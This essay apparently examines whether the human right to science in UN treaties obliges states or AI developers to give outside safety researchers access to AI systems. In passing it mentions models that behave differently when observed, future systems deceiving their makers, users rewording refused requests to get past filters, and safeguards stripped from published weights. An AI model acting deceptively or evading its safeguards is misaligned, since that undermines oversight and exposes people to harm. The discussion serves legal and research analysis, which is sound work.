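# Does the human right to science create duties to enable independent AI safety research?

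## The right to science and the research it might protect

The right to science is the human right to take part in scientific progress and to enjoy its benefits. The United Nations proclaimed it in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and wrote it into a binding treaty in 1966. Governments then largely ignored it. The modest literature on the right deals mainly with access to knowledge and its tension with patents and copyright.

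Applying the right to science to artificial intelligence is new and untested. A small number of companies, the developers, train and control the most capable AI systems. People outside those companies have good reason to study how the systems fail, but they can usually do so only on the developer's terms. A chemist who doubts a manufacturer's claims about a drug can buy the drug and analyse it, but someone who buys access to an AI system over the internet receives only its answers, while the system stays on the company's computers. The contract may also forbid some kinds of testing. The developer can close the account, refuse to hand over data, or ask to approve a paper before it appears. Does the right to science oblige states, or the companies themselves, to let outsiders study these systems and share what they learn about safety?

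### The treaty texts

Article 27(1) of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone the right to join in cultural life, to enjoy the arts and "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration is not a treaty, but Porsdam Mann, Donders and colleagues write in *Advocating for science progress as a human right* that lawyers now generally take it to reflect customary law, which binds every state. That claim is stronger for the Declaration's ban on torture than for its article on science.

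Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), from here on "the Covenant", is firmer ground. It has been in force since 3 January 1976 and binds the states that have ratified it. Four of its provisions concern science:

- Article 15(1)(b) contains the right of everyone "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".
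- Under Article 15(2), the steps that states take towards this right must include those needed for "the conservation, the development and the diffusion of science and culture".
- In Article 15(3), states undertake "to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity".
- In Article 15(4), states "recognize the benefits" of encouraging international contacts and co-operation in science and culture.

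States make a promise in the third of these provisions but only acknowledge that something is good in the fourth. In *Codifying the human right to science*, Schabas (2023) shows from the negotiating record that this difference was deliberate. Czechoslovakia had proposed that states "will encourage" scientific co-operation, the United Kingdom questioned whether the paragraph should impose an obligation, and Saudi Arabia proposed the milder verb that was adopted.

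Article 15 binds the states that are parties to the Covenant. Companies are not parties, so a duty on an AI developer has to come through a state's law or from some other source. A developer might try to invoke Article 15(1)(c) in its own favor, since it protects the "moral and material interests" of authors in their scientific work. But that right belongs to human creators, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that both scholars and official documents carefully distinguish it from existing intellectual property law.

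### How the right came about

The idea reached the United Nations from the Americas. In December 1945 four members of the Inter-American Juridical Committee signed a draft declaration with an article on sharing the benefits of science, which Schabas identifies as the ancestor of both later texts. The draft went further than any text that followed. Two clauses, both later dropped, would have obliged states to keep patent and copyright law from producing monopolies that shut people out of those benefits, and to protect citizens from discoveries used to spread fear.

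John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who prepared the first draft of the Universal Declaration, kept only a short phrase about sharing in the benefits of science. In December 1947 some members of the working group wanted to move the phrase to the preamble, but it stayed among the articles by three votes to one, with two abstentions. The Soviet delegate asked whether "sharing" would force people to reveal patented discoveries. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the group, proposed a comment to rule that out. The comment went into the working group's report but not into the final report of the session. Schabas finds the worry odd, because an inventor has to disclose an invention in order to patent it. The exchange does little to settle the position of AI developers, whose most valuable information is often kept as a trade secret rather than patented. But it does show that delegates saw early on how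 the right might be used against the holders of secrets, and that the chair did not want this.

In 1948, delegates debated whether the right was about receiving science or doing it. Peng-chun Chang of China proposed a right to "share in scientific advancement". The Cuban delegate objected that not everyone had the gifts to contribute to science and wanted the text to mention benefits. The final wording joined the two ideas, and the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. In *The Dawning of a Right* (2021), Mancisidor takes "share" to mean active participation, partly because the French and Spanish texts use the verb "participate". Not everyone reads the treaty so broadly.

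Delegates also argued about what science is for. The Soviet Union wanted the article to require that science serve progress, democracy and peace. Roosevelt answered that the United States would not agree to place science "at the service of politics", and the majority voted the amendment down. Czechoslovakia proposed a version of it again in 1957, during work on the Covenant, and lost by 35 votes to 21, with 16 abstentions. The resulting treaty text makes it hard for a government to use it to dictate what scientists study, but it also gives AI safety research no priority over other subjects.

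The guarantee of research freedom in Article 15(3) came from an American draft of 1952, which at first left out the benefits of science. Venezuela's delegate protested that powerful economic or political interests were suppressing discoveries in many countries. Poland and Uruguay moved to restore the benefits clause, and Roosevelt accepted it on condition that nobody read it as infringing recognised rights, including commercial ones. A General Assembly committee approved the article in 1957 by 71 votes to none, and the Assembly adopted the Covenant in 1966.

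Very little happened for several decades after that. A 2018 literature review by Porsdam Mann and colleagues found 52 studies that met its criteria, 42 of which noted a tension with intellectual property. The review also pointed out that the United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has not ratified it. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which is a much lighter obligation than carrying it out. The difference matters a good deal here because several of the leading AI developers are American companies.

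Interest in the right revived in 2009, when UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, brought scholars and officials together in Venice. They produced the Venice Statement, an expert text on what the right means. Three years later Farida Shaheed, the UN's independent expert on cultural rights, still described the scope of the right as underdeveloped. *The right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications* (Shaheed, 2012) divided the right's content into four parts: access to the benefits of science without discrimination; opportunities for all to contribute, together with freedom of research; participation in decisions about science; and an environment in which science can be preserved, developed and spread.

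The fullest official interpretation is *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), by the UN committee that monitors the Covenant. The Committee conceded that when states report on their record, they give science less attention than almost any other part of the Covenant. Its discussion of AI chiefly covers discrimination by algorithms, the need for explainable decisions, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. It does not discuss safety testing of AI models, or whether anyone could compel a company to give access to one. Four years later, in *Right to participate in science*, Xanthaki (2024), who later held Shaheed's cultural rights post, still found that the human rights aspects of science received too little attention.

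### What states owe, and when

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights ("the Committee") monitors how states carry out the Covenant. It consists of 18 independent experts, according to *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a fact sheet from ECOSOC, the UN council that created it in 1985. According to UNHCR's *UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR)* (2019), a state sends its first report within two years of accepting the Covenant and another every five years after that. The Committee responds with its concerns and recommendations.

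A general comment is the Committee's published view of what part of the treaty means. The Committee decided in 1988 to begin writing them, and stated in its *General Comments Adopted by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* that their purpose was to help states with their reports. The comments have since become the usual starting point for interpreting the Covenant. They carry considerable weight but are not binding in themselves, so a government or national court may disagree with one. When the Committee reads a duty into Article 15 that the text does not plainly state, the strength of that duty depends on how persuasive the reading is.

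Human rights lawyers sort a state's duties into three kinds, which the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. A state must respect a right by not interfering with it, protect it by stopping others from interfering, and fulfil it by adopting measures that help people enjoy it in full. In the Committee's examples for science, respect includes ending censorship that blocks scientific knowledge, and protection includes making sure that private investment in scientific institutions does not restrict researchers' freedom. Fulfilment includes providing grants, education and effective remedies.

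If AI safety research falls under the right to science, charging a researcher over a good-faith test of a chatbot would raise a question about the state's duty to respect that right. The duty to protect would be relevant if a developer closed the researcher's account to prevent an awkward finding, because the interference would come from a private company. An argument for public funding would rest on the duty to fulfil if no university could afford the computing power to repeat a developer's experiment.

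States do not have to fulfil all of these duties immediately. Article 2(1) of the Covenant requires a state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards full realisation of the rights, but lets it get there gradually, which lawyers call progressive realisation. A poor state may take longer, but it may not put off starting. The High Commissioner's office says that every state, whatever its means, must immediately end discrimination, start taking deliberate steps, avoid going backwards without strong justification, meet certain minimum duties, and honour those rights that do not depend on gradual progress. It lists the freedom of research in Article 15(3) as an example of such a right. A researcher can therefore already claim that the state must not obstruct a study, while a claim that it should build a public AI laboratory is subject to budgets and competing needs.

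The minimum duties are called core obligations. A state must treat them as a priority, and if it fails to meet one, it must show that it made every reasonable effort. The Committee lists twelve for science, most of which concern matters such as schooling, the position of women and girls, and health. Two come close to the topic of AI safety research. They require states to remove limits on research freedom that the Covenant does not allow, and to eliminate laws, policies and practices that unjustifiably restrict access to scientific knowledge and information. Which restrictions are unjustifiable remains largely open to argument.

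Article 4 of the Covenant allows states to limit a right only if the limit has a basis in law, is compatible with the nature of the right, and serves only the general welfare in a democratic society. The Committee also requires proportionality. Where several measures would achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts rights least, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit.

### Independent AI safety research and the access it needs

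Independent AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail, mislead or enable harm, by people whose methods and conclusions the developer does not control. It includes testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and whether a model behaves differently when it is being observed. A university group can use a developer's free credits and still be independent. Outside consultants are not independent if they need the developer's consent to publish unfavorable findings.

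Developers do their own safety research, some of it very good, and this definition is not a criticism of that work. The argument for also having outside researchers is an old one in other industries. When it discusses private research, the Committee cites tobacco companies that supported studies related to their own business, and asks for mechanisms to disclose such conflicts of interest.

The kind of access researchers need may depend on what they want to know, such as whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison.

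| Access | What the researcher receives | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | The product as any customer gets it | Can an ordinary user get instructions by rewording a request that the chatbot first refused? |
| Model without its safeguards | A version that lacks the filters and the training to refuse | How much useful help could the model give if someone got past the safeguards? |
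| Internal model data | The weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the activations (the values computed during each answer) | When the model answers a disguised request, is there a detectable signal in the activations that the request is dangerous? |
| Training records | The training texts, the ratings used to shape behaviour, and logs of changes | Which documents contained the method, and could the developer have left them out? |
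| Staff | Interviews and internal reports | Did the company's own testers find the weakness before release, and why did the release go ahead? |

The difference between the first two rows shows why access matters. If the public chatbot refuses every request, the researchers cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter caught their wording. The distinction is important for safety because filters can fail. Testing a version without safeguards lets the researchers tell which explanation is correct.

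Access further down the table tends to cost the developer more and expose it to greater risk. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's controls, and training records may contain personal data or commercial secrets. The rows do not always build on one another. An outside assessor might interview staff without ever seeing the weights, and the embedded evaluator programmes of 2026, which place outsiders inside a developer, combine different kinds of access. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power inspect the internal data and remove many of the safeguards without permission. Even then, outsiders usually have no access to the training records or the staff.

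The kinds of research in the table also differ legally. Someone who tests a public product mainly needs others not to interfere. For everything below the first row, the researcher needs the developer to hand something over, unless the weights are already public. A right not to be obstructed does not obviously require the developer to do so.

### The argument in five premises

The UN documents contain parts of the argument for a duty to enable this research, but none of them makes the whole argument. They cover science and businesses in general, so applying them to safety research on privately held AI models is an inference that needs five premises.

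1. Independent AI safety research falls within the right to science. This requires that the right cover doing science as well as receiving its benefits, and that the testing of a commercial product can count as science.
2. The right can ground duties to enable the research, beyond a duty to leave researchers alone. One difficulty is that safety knowledge benefits everyone, while a human right belongs to each person individually.
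3. Those duties reach systems held by private companies, either because states must regulate the companies or because the companies have responsibilities of their own. If this premise fails, the right may still protect people who test products already on the market.
4. Security concerns do not defeat the duties. Some findings about AI systems could help an attacker, and so could a leaked model, so the most that this premise can support is access and publication under conditions.
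5. Someone can enforce the duties, whether a court, a regulator or an international body. Without this, a researcher who has lost access may have a sound claim and nowhere to take it.

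## How General Comment 25 reads the treaty, and whether AI safety research is covered

The first premise is that independent AI safety research falls within the right to science. The treaty's wording leaves some doubt about this. Article 15(1)(b) mentions only a right "to enjoy the benefits" of scientific progress, and a person can enjoy the benefits of a vaccine without helping to develop it.

### Three readings of the right

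The narrowest reading gives people only a right to receive what science produces. It rests mainly on the wording of Article 15(1)(b). The Universal Declaration had included a right to "share in" scientific advancement, but the states that negotiated the Covenant left those words out. The legal scholar Samantha Besson argues in *The 'Human Right to Science' qua right to participate in science* (2023) that the Cold War explains the omission. Western governments were defending individual freedom and the market, Eastern governments were defending the state, and neither side wanted a right with a strong social dimension. Besson regrets the omission and wants to revive the participatory right, but accepts that the 1966 wording covers only enjoyment.

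Governments' reports on the right also fit the narrow reading better than a broad one. Besson finds few traces of the right in the periodic reports that states send to the Committee, and the fewest in those of developed states, especially Western ones. When governments do name specific scientific rights, they mostly name the freedom of scientists and access to scientific knowledge. There is too little practice on wider participation to show that states agree about it. The narrow reading could still help AI safety research, because freedom to investigate and access to knowledge are two of the things it needs most. But governments that report on access to knowledge may mean libraries and journals, and Besson's summary gives no reason to think they mean a company's internal test results.

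The Committee and Xanthaki, the UN's independent expert on cultural rights, take the broader view that everyone also has a right to take part in doing science and in decisions about its direction. Xanthaki puts participation at the centre of the right and argues that participation and access depend on each other. People cannot take part in science without knowledge, data and technology. In turn, patients such as pregnant women or people with HIV are more likely to get suitable treatment if researchers include them in trials.

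One objection to a right to participate in science is that few people have the training, which was also the Cuban delegate's worry in 1948. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff concedes that such a right "may seem absurd" at first sight, but answers that science is a social practice and that political and social assumptions help decide who gets a chance to join it. He also draws on the idea of contributive justice, which holds that it is unjust for some people to have no opportunity to contribute to the well-being of others. Xanthaki answers more practically that people can take part in different ways, and that the right does not require anyone to give every opinion the same weight.

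On the third reading, the right also protects people from the harms of science. Besson defends this view in *Anticipation under the human right to science* (2023), which treats protection from adverse effects as part of the right, alongside participation and benefits. Xanthaki takes a similar view. The treaty text offers little direct support, since Article 15 mentions benefits but not harms. The drafting history is mixed. Besson traces the concern to the negotiations of the 1940s, when racist biology and nuclear energy had shown that scientific progress could occur without social progress. Yet the drafters dropped the early clause on discoveries used to spread fear, and they twice voted down proposals to tie science to peaceful purposes. It is therefore less clear that they made protection from harm part of the right, though they were clearly worried about harm.

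The reading of Article 15(1)(b) affects what AI safety researchers could claim. If the right covers only benefits, the public may have a claim to safety knowledge once somebody has produced it. A right to participate would support people who want to produce that knowledge. A right to protection from harm gives a state a reason to care about AI safety in particular, but the state might act on it by inspecting developers itself rather than involving outside researchers. Whichever reading is correct, Article 15(3) separately protects the freedom needed for scientific research, and its wording is not confined to professional scientists. The dispute over Article 15(1)(b) therefore matters most for claims to more than freedom from interference.

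### From "enjoy the benefits" to "participate in"

Paragraphs 9 to 11 of General Comment 25 set out the case for participation made by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Committee begins by rejecting a rigid division between scientists who produce knowledge and a general population that merely receives the benefits. It considers this division contrary to a proper interpretation under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out how to interpret treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter looks for the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Committee appeals here to context, object and purpose, but does not mention ordinary meaning, where its case is weakest.

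The argument from context relies on the neighbouring Article 15(1)(a), which gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life. The Committee understands culture as all the manifestations of human existence and finds it reasonable to count scientific activity as part of it. On this reading, everyone's right to take part in cultural life includes taking part in science. Shaheed had already stressed the link between the rights to culture and science in 2012.

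But the drafters put culture and science in separate clauses and used different verbs, "take part in" for culture and "enjoy" for science. Interpreters usually assume that such differences in wording reflect a difference in meaning. A defender of the Committee could reply that if doing science is a way of taking part in culture, Article 15(1)(a) protects it even if Article 15(1)(b) does not. This seems the best argument for a right to participate in science, although it makes that right depend on a broad definition of culture.

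The Committee also argues from the word "benefits", which it reads as including material products such as vaccines, scientific knowledge itself, and the role of science in forming critical and responsible citizens. In paragraph 10 it adds the development of the critical mind and of the faculties that go with doing science. People can't get those from a product, so they have to do some science to enjoy this benefit. The argument is ingenious, but it doesn't prove as much as the Committee needs, because a good school laboratory can train a critical mind without giving anyone a claim to take part in research on the most advanced technology.

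The Committee also relies on the drafting record, which it says shows that states intended Article 15 to develop Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, which covers participation as well as benefits. The Covenant's preamble refers to the Declaration, and states negotiated the Covenant to give the Declaration's rights legal force. But the Vienna Convention treats drafting records only as a supplementary aid, to confirm a meaning or to settle one that remains unclear. Besson draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that states knew of the Declaration's participatory wording and dropped it.

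Finally, like Mancisidor, the Committee argues from other language versions of the Declaration, adding the Russian to the French and Spanish. These versions are good evidence of what the Declaration means, but they help to interpret the Covenant only if the Covenant kept the Declaration's meaning, which is the point in dispute. The argument therefore gives no new reason to a reader who has already rejected the argument from drafting history.

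The Committee has shown that Article 15 can reasonably be read to include participation in science, but not that a state which reads it more narrowly is legally wrong.

### How much authority the Committee's reading has

The quality of the Committee's reasoning matters because its comments are not binding. In *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann (2024) assess that reasoning by its "normative legitimacy", the extent to which an interpretation is coherent, determinative, transparent, consistent with the wider legal system and faithful to the methods of international law, especially those of the Vienna Convention. They apply this standard to the Committee's treatment of "science", "enjoy the benefits" and "participation".

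The Committee presented its reading as an innovation, but Mazibrada and colleagues find that it mostly built on existing ideas, and they count this in its favour. A treaty body's reading is easier to defend when it consolidates an understanding that others already share than when it invents one. Mazibrada and colleagues do not consider General Comment 25 comprehensive, and see it as a starting point for state practice and for more detailed interpretation by the Committee and the courts.

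Besson also favours participation but is more critical of the Committee. Besson argues that it is not enough to declare the right participatory when the treaty's wording no longer describes it that way. The interpretations of UN bodies also lack the democratic authority that broad agreement among states could give them, because states have done so little with the right. Besson tries to supply the missing reason for treating the right as participatory, arguing that science is valuable partly because people do it together. A community has to build up knowledge and keep contesting it, which no isolated individual can do.

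That reason fits AI safety research fairly well, because outside researchers spend much of their time contesting developers' claims about their own systems. But Besson is offering what seems to be the best justification of the right, on a subject about which governments have said very little. A lawyer who relies on the participatory reading in court should expect to have to argue for it, and any further conclusion about AI depends on winning that argument.

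### Whether testing an AI system is science

The Committee takes its definition of science from a 2017 UNESCO recommendation, which describes science as an organised attempt to discover how things cause or affect one another. Science studies observed phenomena objectively and validates its findings through data sharing and peer review. The Committee itself adds that knowledge counts as science only if it rests on critical inquiry and is open to testing and falsification. Knowledge that rests solely on tradition, revelation or authority does not qualify. The term covers both the activity and its results, in the natural and the social sciences.

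Much AI safety research easily meets this definition. Suppose a team suspects that a chatbot gives riskier medical advice to users who claim to be doctors. The team writes 300 questions and sends each one twice, once with the claim and once without. Physicians score the answers without knowing which version produced them, and the team publishes the questions, answers and scores. The results could contradict the team's suspicion, and anyone with an account can try to repeat the work.

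General Comment 25's definition of science contains no exception for the study of manufactured things, so it can cover AI safety research even if some might call that research product testing, as a drug trial also is. The Committee also lists information and communications technology among the applications of science.

A more serious difficulty is that outsiders often cannot repeat a test on a commercial AI system. A model may give different answers to the same question, but researchers can handle this by asking it many times. It is harder when the developer changes or withdraws the model, because nobody outside the company can then check the result. UNESCO's definition requires only that theory be capable of validation "in the short or long term", and a claim about a withdrawn model remains testable for as long as the developer keeps a copy. It would also be odd if a company could make a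 study unscientific by deleting the model it examined.

The definition fits theoretical work less well. Someone who proves a theorem about the limits of a monitoring method is not studying observed phenomena in the ordinary sense. An essay on how some future system might deceive its makers may contain nothing testable yet. Xanthaki asks for an open reading of "validation" and "falsifiability", so that they do not entrench a single method. She also reports that some respondents to a UN questionnaire define science by its purpose, including one who described it as "a serious, planned attempt to determine the truth". The theorem easily meets that definition, and a careful essay probably does too. It is doubtful that the essay meets the Committee's own definition. However, the Committee probably did not intend a strict test, because it refers to both falsification and verification, which philosophers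 have often treated as rival accounts of science.

### Who is protected

**A university team with a paid account** is the easiest case. The definition of science does not depend on how researchers obtain what they study, so if the team breaks the developer's terms of use, its work is still science. The remaining question is whether anyone may penalise the researchers for the breach.

The Committee expressly includes "citizen science", meaning ordinary people doing science, and wants states to actively facilitate it as well as refrain from preventing it. Whether a hobbyist who publishes a chatbot's failures is doing science depends on the method. A single screenshot of a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose is an observation, perhaps an important one, and freedom of expression may protect the person who posts it. The hobbyist has a much stronger claim to be doing science after asking the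 question fifty times, recording the dates and model version, and publishing the harmless answers along with the dangerous ones.

Xanthaki's account partly supports hobbyists. It counts coders and software developers among the participants in science and gives reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) as an example of public science. But Xanthaki also warns that amateurs must not drown out certified scientists, and says states must restrict low-quality applications of knowledge. A government could easily misuse that advice, and it suits AI badly because many of the people with the best credentials work for the developers whose claims need checking.

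The International Science Council interprets the right more generously in *The Right to Participate in and Benefit from Science* (2024), saying that it belongs to everyone and not only to scientists. Its interpretation also includes a right to challenge established knowledge and a right to communicate "both positive and negative findings". A hobbyist who looked for a flaw in an AI system and found none could rely on the right to communicate findings as much as one who found something alarming. However, the Council represents scientific organisations, and its interpretation is not a source of law.

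**A journalist.** Journalists who run their own systematic tests are in the same position as the hobbyist. Those who only report other people's results have a weaker claim to be doing science, but the Committee counts disseminating scientific knowledge as part of "doing science". Xanthaki goes further, arguing that scientific freedom can protect people whose work is close to science, including journalists. A reporter would still do better to rely first on freedom of expression, because Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects it directly and the United States has ratified that treaty.

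An evaluation can still be science when the developer pays for it. The Committee accepts privately funded research. It also says that freedom of research includes protecting researchers' independent judgment from undue influence and allowing them to choose their aims and methods. A hired evaluator may therefore have a right that the state should protect against the client. If the client can suppress the report, the evaluator may still be doing competent science, but the work is not independent and gives the public no check on the developer.

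Nothing in the Covenant suggests that a developer's own safety researchers lose the right to science by joining the company. Xanthaki lists representatives of the private sector among those who take part in science. The freedoms the Committee describes include questioning the ethical value of a project and withdrawing from it on grounds of conscience. A safety researcher who objects to an experiment could invoke these freedoms, and the state's duty to protect the right would then apply to how the employer reacts. The company cannot use its employees' freedom to justify keeping everyone else out.

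### Whether secret in-house testing counts

Developers run many safety tests whose data they never release. On a strict reading, these tests are not science, because UNESCO's definition of science includes validation through sharing and peer review. The Committee adds in paragraph 53 that secrecy is in principle contrary to the integrity of science.

The strict reading would remove a developer's safety staff from the protection of the right as soon as their employer classified their work. It would also give developers a reason not to publish. Article 15(2) requires states to take steps for the diffusion of science, and if unpublished testing is not science, a developer could keep its results outside that provision by withholding them.

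The International Court of Justice faced a similar question in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), when Japan defended its whale hunt under a treaty exception for scientific research. An expert witness proposed criteria for research that included peer review. The Court declined to adopt them or to define research in general. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, and ruled against Japan. The case is only an analogy, since it concerned a different treaty. But if a court approached AI testing in the same way, it would be less concerned about secrecy than about tests too weak to find the dangers they were meant to detect.

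The Committee's distinction between process and results suggests a better answer than the strict reading. A developer's staff can follow a scientific process in private, with clear hypotheses, proper comparisons and colleagues from another team who try to refute the result. Their results are testable in principle, but until someone outside the company can test them, the public has only the company's word. A bare announcement that testing showed a model to be safe is therefore, for the public, close to the knowledge based on authority that the Committee excludes.

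In paragraph 18, the Committee also says that states should rely on widely accepted scientific knowledge, in dialogue with the scientific community, when they regulate and certify new applications of science for public use. A regulator that approved an AI system based solely on undisclosed company tests would find it hard to show that it had done this. The Committee itself did not draw this conclusion about AI. The conclusion concerns the evidence a state should rely on, and does not by itself entitle any particular researcher to see a developer's data.

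### Information about risks and a part in controlling them

Other paragraphs bear more directly on safety. In paragraph 17, the Committee says that information about the risks and benefits of science and technology should be accessible without discrimination. In paragraph 56, it says that participation includes a right to information and to take part in controlling the risks of particular scientific processes and their applications. It links this right to the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for ignoring serious possible harm. In paragraph 57, it adds that the risks should be made public in controversial cases so that society can decide through open deliberation whether to accept them.

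Xanthaki wants the public, including the communities most likely to suffer harm, to help anticipate it and not merely be consulted, and distrusts technical impact assessments as a substitute for joint decisions. Besson shares this distrust and criticises the Committee for borrowing its approach to risk from other areas of law. If science alone determines which of its own risks are acceptable, Besson argues, it ends up validating itself. This worry is understandable in the case of AI, where the developer usually builds the system, designs the tests and decides what counts as passing.

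These paragraphs apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and they give the public a strong claim to know about risks that someone has already identified. They offer much less guidance on risks that nobody has investigated. "Accessible without discrimination" may mean only that any available information must be open to everyone on equal terms. The Committee does not say who must produce the information, whether a company must release what it holds, or whether outsiders must be able to investigate for themselves.

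Supporters of independent AI safety research have to supply that step. They can argue that people cannot help to control a risk that only the developer has measured, and that the developer has a financial interest in understating it. This is a good argument, but it does not rule out other arrangements, such as a state sending its own inspectors, or requiring developers to publish detailed reports and punishing them for false ones. Independent researchers become hard to replace where the inspectors lack expertise, or where the state has an interest in finding that the risk is low.

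The closest published argument concerns social media. Maria Diory Rabajante, a doctoral researcher in public law, argues in *Platforms as Sites of Experimentation* (2026) that online platforms continuously experiment on their users, and that the public therefore has a right under Article 15 to take part in companies' decisions about platform design. Rabajante therefore calls for public participation in these decisions, data access for researchers, and audits of the algorithms.

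Rabajante has to show that running a platform is a form of science. The case for AI safety research can rest on a weaker premise, because the outside researchers are plainly doing science even if the developer is only selling a product. It is therefore easier to argue that the right covers the researchers, but this does not establish that the developer must open its systems to them.

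## Whether an individual right can ground a duty to provide a public good

The second premise is that the right to science can justify a duty to enable researchers' work, as well as a duty to leave them alone. A duty to enable their work burdens others, who must pay for it, hand over data or set up an institution. Philosophers have a particular reason to doubt that one person's right can justify such burdens when the result is a public good.

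One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Street lighting is the classic example. Safety knowledge has the first property, since a thousand laboratories can use the same published test for dangerous behaviour, but it has the second only once somebody publishes it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, recall the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors had to wait until 1723, when Jan Palfijn published the details of a similar device. An AI developer can keep a safety finding secret in the same way. But if it uses the finding to repair a dangerous model, it is harder to restrict who benefits, because the repair also makes people who have never heard of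 the company safer.

### Raz's test for a right

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, sets out the interest theory of rights, on which a person has a right if, other things being equal, some aspect of that person's well-being is reason enough to hold that someone else has a duty. For example, a pedestrian has a right not to be assaulted because the pedestrian's interest in safety is reason enough for everyone else to have a duty not to attack. A singer has an interest in applause but no right to it, because that interest is not enough to give anyone a duty to clap.

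On this theory the right justifies the duty, so an old right can produce new duties when circumstances change. Raz's example is the right to political participation, which requires a government to publish its plans before deciding on them, but only in a complex modern state. A lawyer could similarly argue that freedom of research requires more now than it did in 1966, because some of what most needs studying is on a few companies' computers. But Raz adds that the duty to publish government plans was only a moral one. English law did not yet contain it, though the right gave Parliament and the courts a reason to create it.

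The theory also rules out many claims. An interest grounds a right only if the duty would make a significant difference to that interest and competing considerations do not defeat it. A right to life may forbid killing a person without requiring every possible step to keep that person alive.

In *Right-Based Moralities*, Raz considers public goods that are valuable in themselves, such as a tolerant society. Maintaining such a good burdens most of the population, and Raz doubts that one person's interest could justify that burden. Safety knowledge is valuable mainly for the harm it prevents, but the doubt applies to it too, because it concerns the size of the burden and how many people bear it. Raz does not conclude that people may neglect public goods, because on Raz's view some fundamental moral duties do not derive from rights.

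Andrei Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, largely accepts Raz's theory but sees no special difficulty in a right to some public goods. People have a crucial interest in clean air, which justifies duties on others, and it just happens that once the air is clean everyone can breathe it. Marmor objects to rights to goods that people can enjoy only together, such as a shared culture, because such rights would oblige others to hold particular values. Protection from a dangerous AI system doesn't raise this problem, because a person could benefit from it without enjoying it together with others.

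Marmor does not explain why one resident's interest in clean air would justify the cost of cleaning the air of a whole city. But the same question arises for rights that hardly anyone disputes. No single person's interest in avoiding assault would justify paying for a police force, yet most people would think that a state that abolished its police had violated its citizens' rights. Either Raz's doubt is mistaken because it would also rule out a right to police protection, or police protection differs from AI safety research, most likely in how much each person stands to lose.

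### One in a million, eight billion times

As an invented example, suppose a research programme costs $800 million a year and lowers everyone's yearly risk of grave harm from AI by one in a million. Across eight billion people, it would prevent an expected 8,000 grave harms a year, at $100,000 each. Rich countries routinely spend more than that to prevent one death, so the programme would be good value.

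For Ana, one of the eight billion, the risk falls by one in a million, a change she would never notice. If she were the only person to benefit, nobody could reasonably demand that others spend $800 million on her. Her interest therefore fails Raz's test, and so does everyone else's, since they are all in her position.

A defender of the right could divide the cost per person as well as the benefit, but that argument already depends on everyone else's interests. The programme costs ten cents per person, which does not seem too much to ask to spare Ana a one-in-a-million risk of grave harm. But ten cents' worth of research protects nobody, and the cost per person is that low only because eight billion people share the benefit.

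Another approach is to consider the people eventually harmed. Without the programme, about 8,000 more people a year suffer grave harm, and each loses far more than a one-in-a-million chance. If a government could identify them in advance, perhaps as the users of a particular medical device, and did nothing, each would have a strong complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that nobody can identify the victims beforehand. Even if it does not, each victim's claim, taken alone, would have to justify the whole $800 million.

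Raz sees nothing in the idea of a right that forbids adding interests together, and he holds that the right of a group, such as a nation, represents the combined interests of many of its members. On this view, perhaps humanity as a whole has a right to the research. Preda, in *Group rights and shared interests*, questions this account of group rights, which treats stamp collectors and nations alike, as collections of individuals united only by a shared interest. In any case, Article 15 gives its rights to "everyone", and a right of humanity would not by itself give Ana anything to claim.

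At one in a million, the sum supports a strong collective reason to do the research but not an individual right to it. Suppose a government could spend the same $800 million on a vaccine that prevents 20,000 equally grave harms, spread just as evenly. It should buy the vaccine. If everyone had a right to the AI research, that choice would wrong eight billion people, even though it makes every one of them safer. Raz could reply that the competing use of the money defeats the right in this case. But a right that gives way whenever the money would do more good elsewhere adds nothing to a calculation of expected harms.

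The answer might change if the research lowered each person's yearly risk by one in a thousand. It would then prevent eight million expected harms a year, and each person would have a serious interest in it, so the claim would look more like the claim to clean air. The right therefore fails in the example because each person's stake is small, not because people share the benefit. But forecasts of harm from AI differ enormously, as do estimates of how much any piece of research would reduce it, so a right to research based on each person's safety is just as uncertain.

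### Who would owe the duty

Even if each person's stake is large enough, someone has to owe the duty. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects that people cannot claim a right to goods or services until it is settled who must provide them. Everyone can refrain from torture, so each person's right not to be tortured holds against everyone at all times. But a hungry person cannot say which of the world's farmers, governments and charities has done wrong by not sending food. In *Global justice*, O'Neill (2004) adds that the duty-bearers must be able to carry out their obligations, so it is not enough to assume that states or "the international community" have the power to secure a right.

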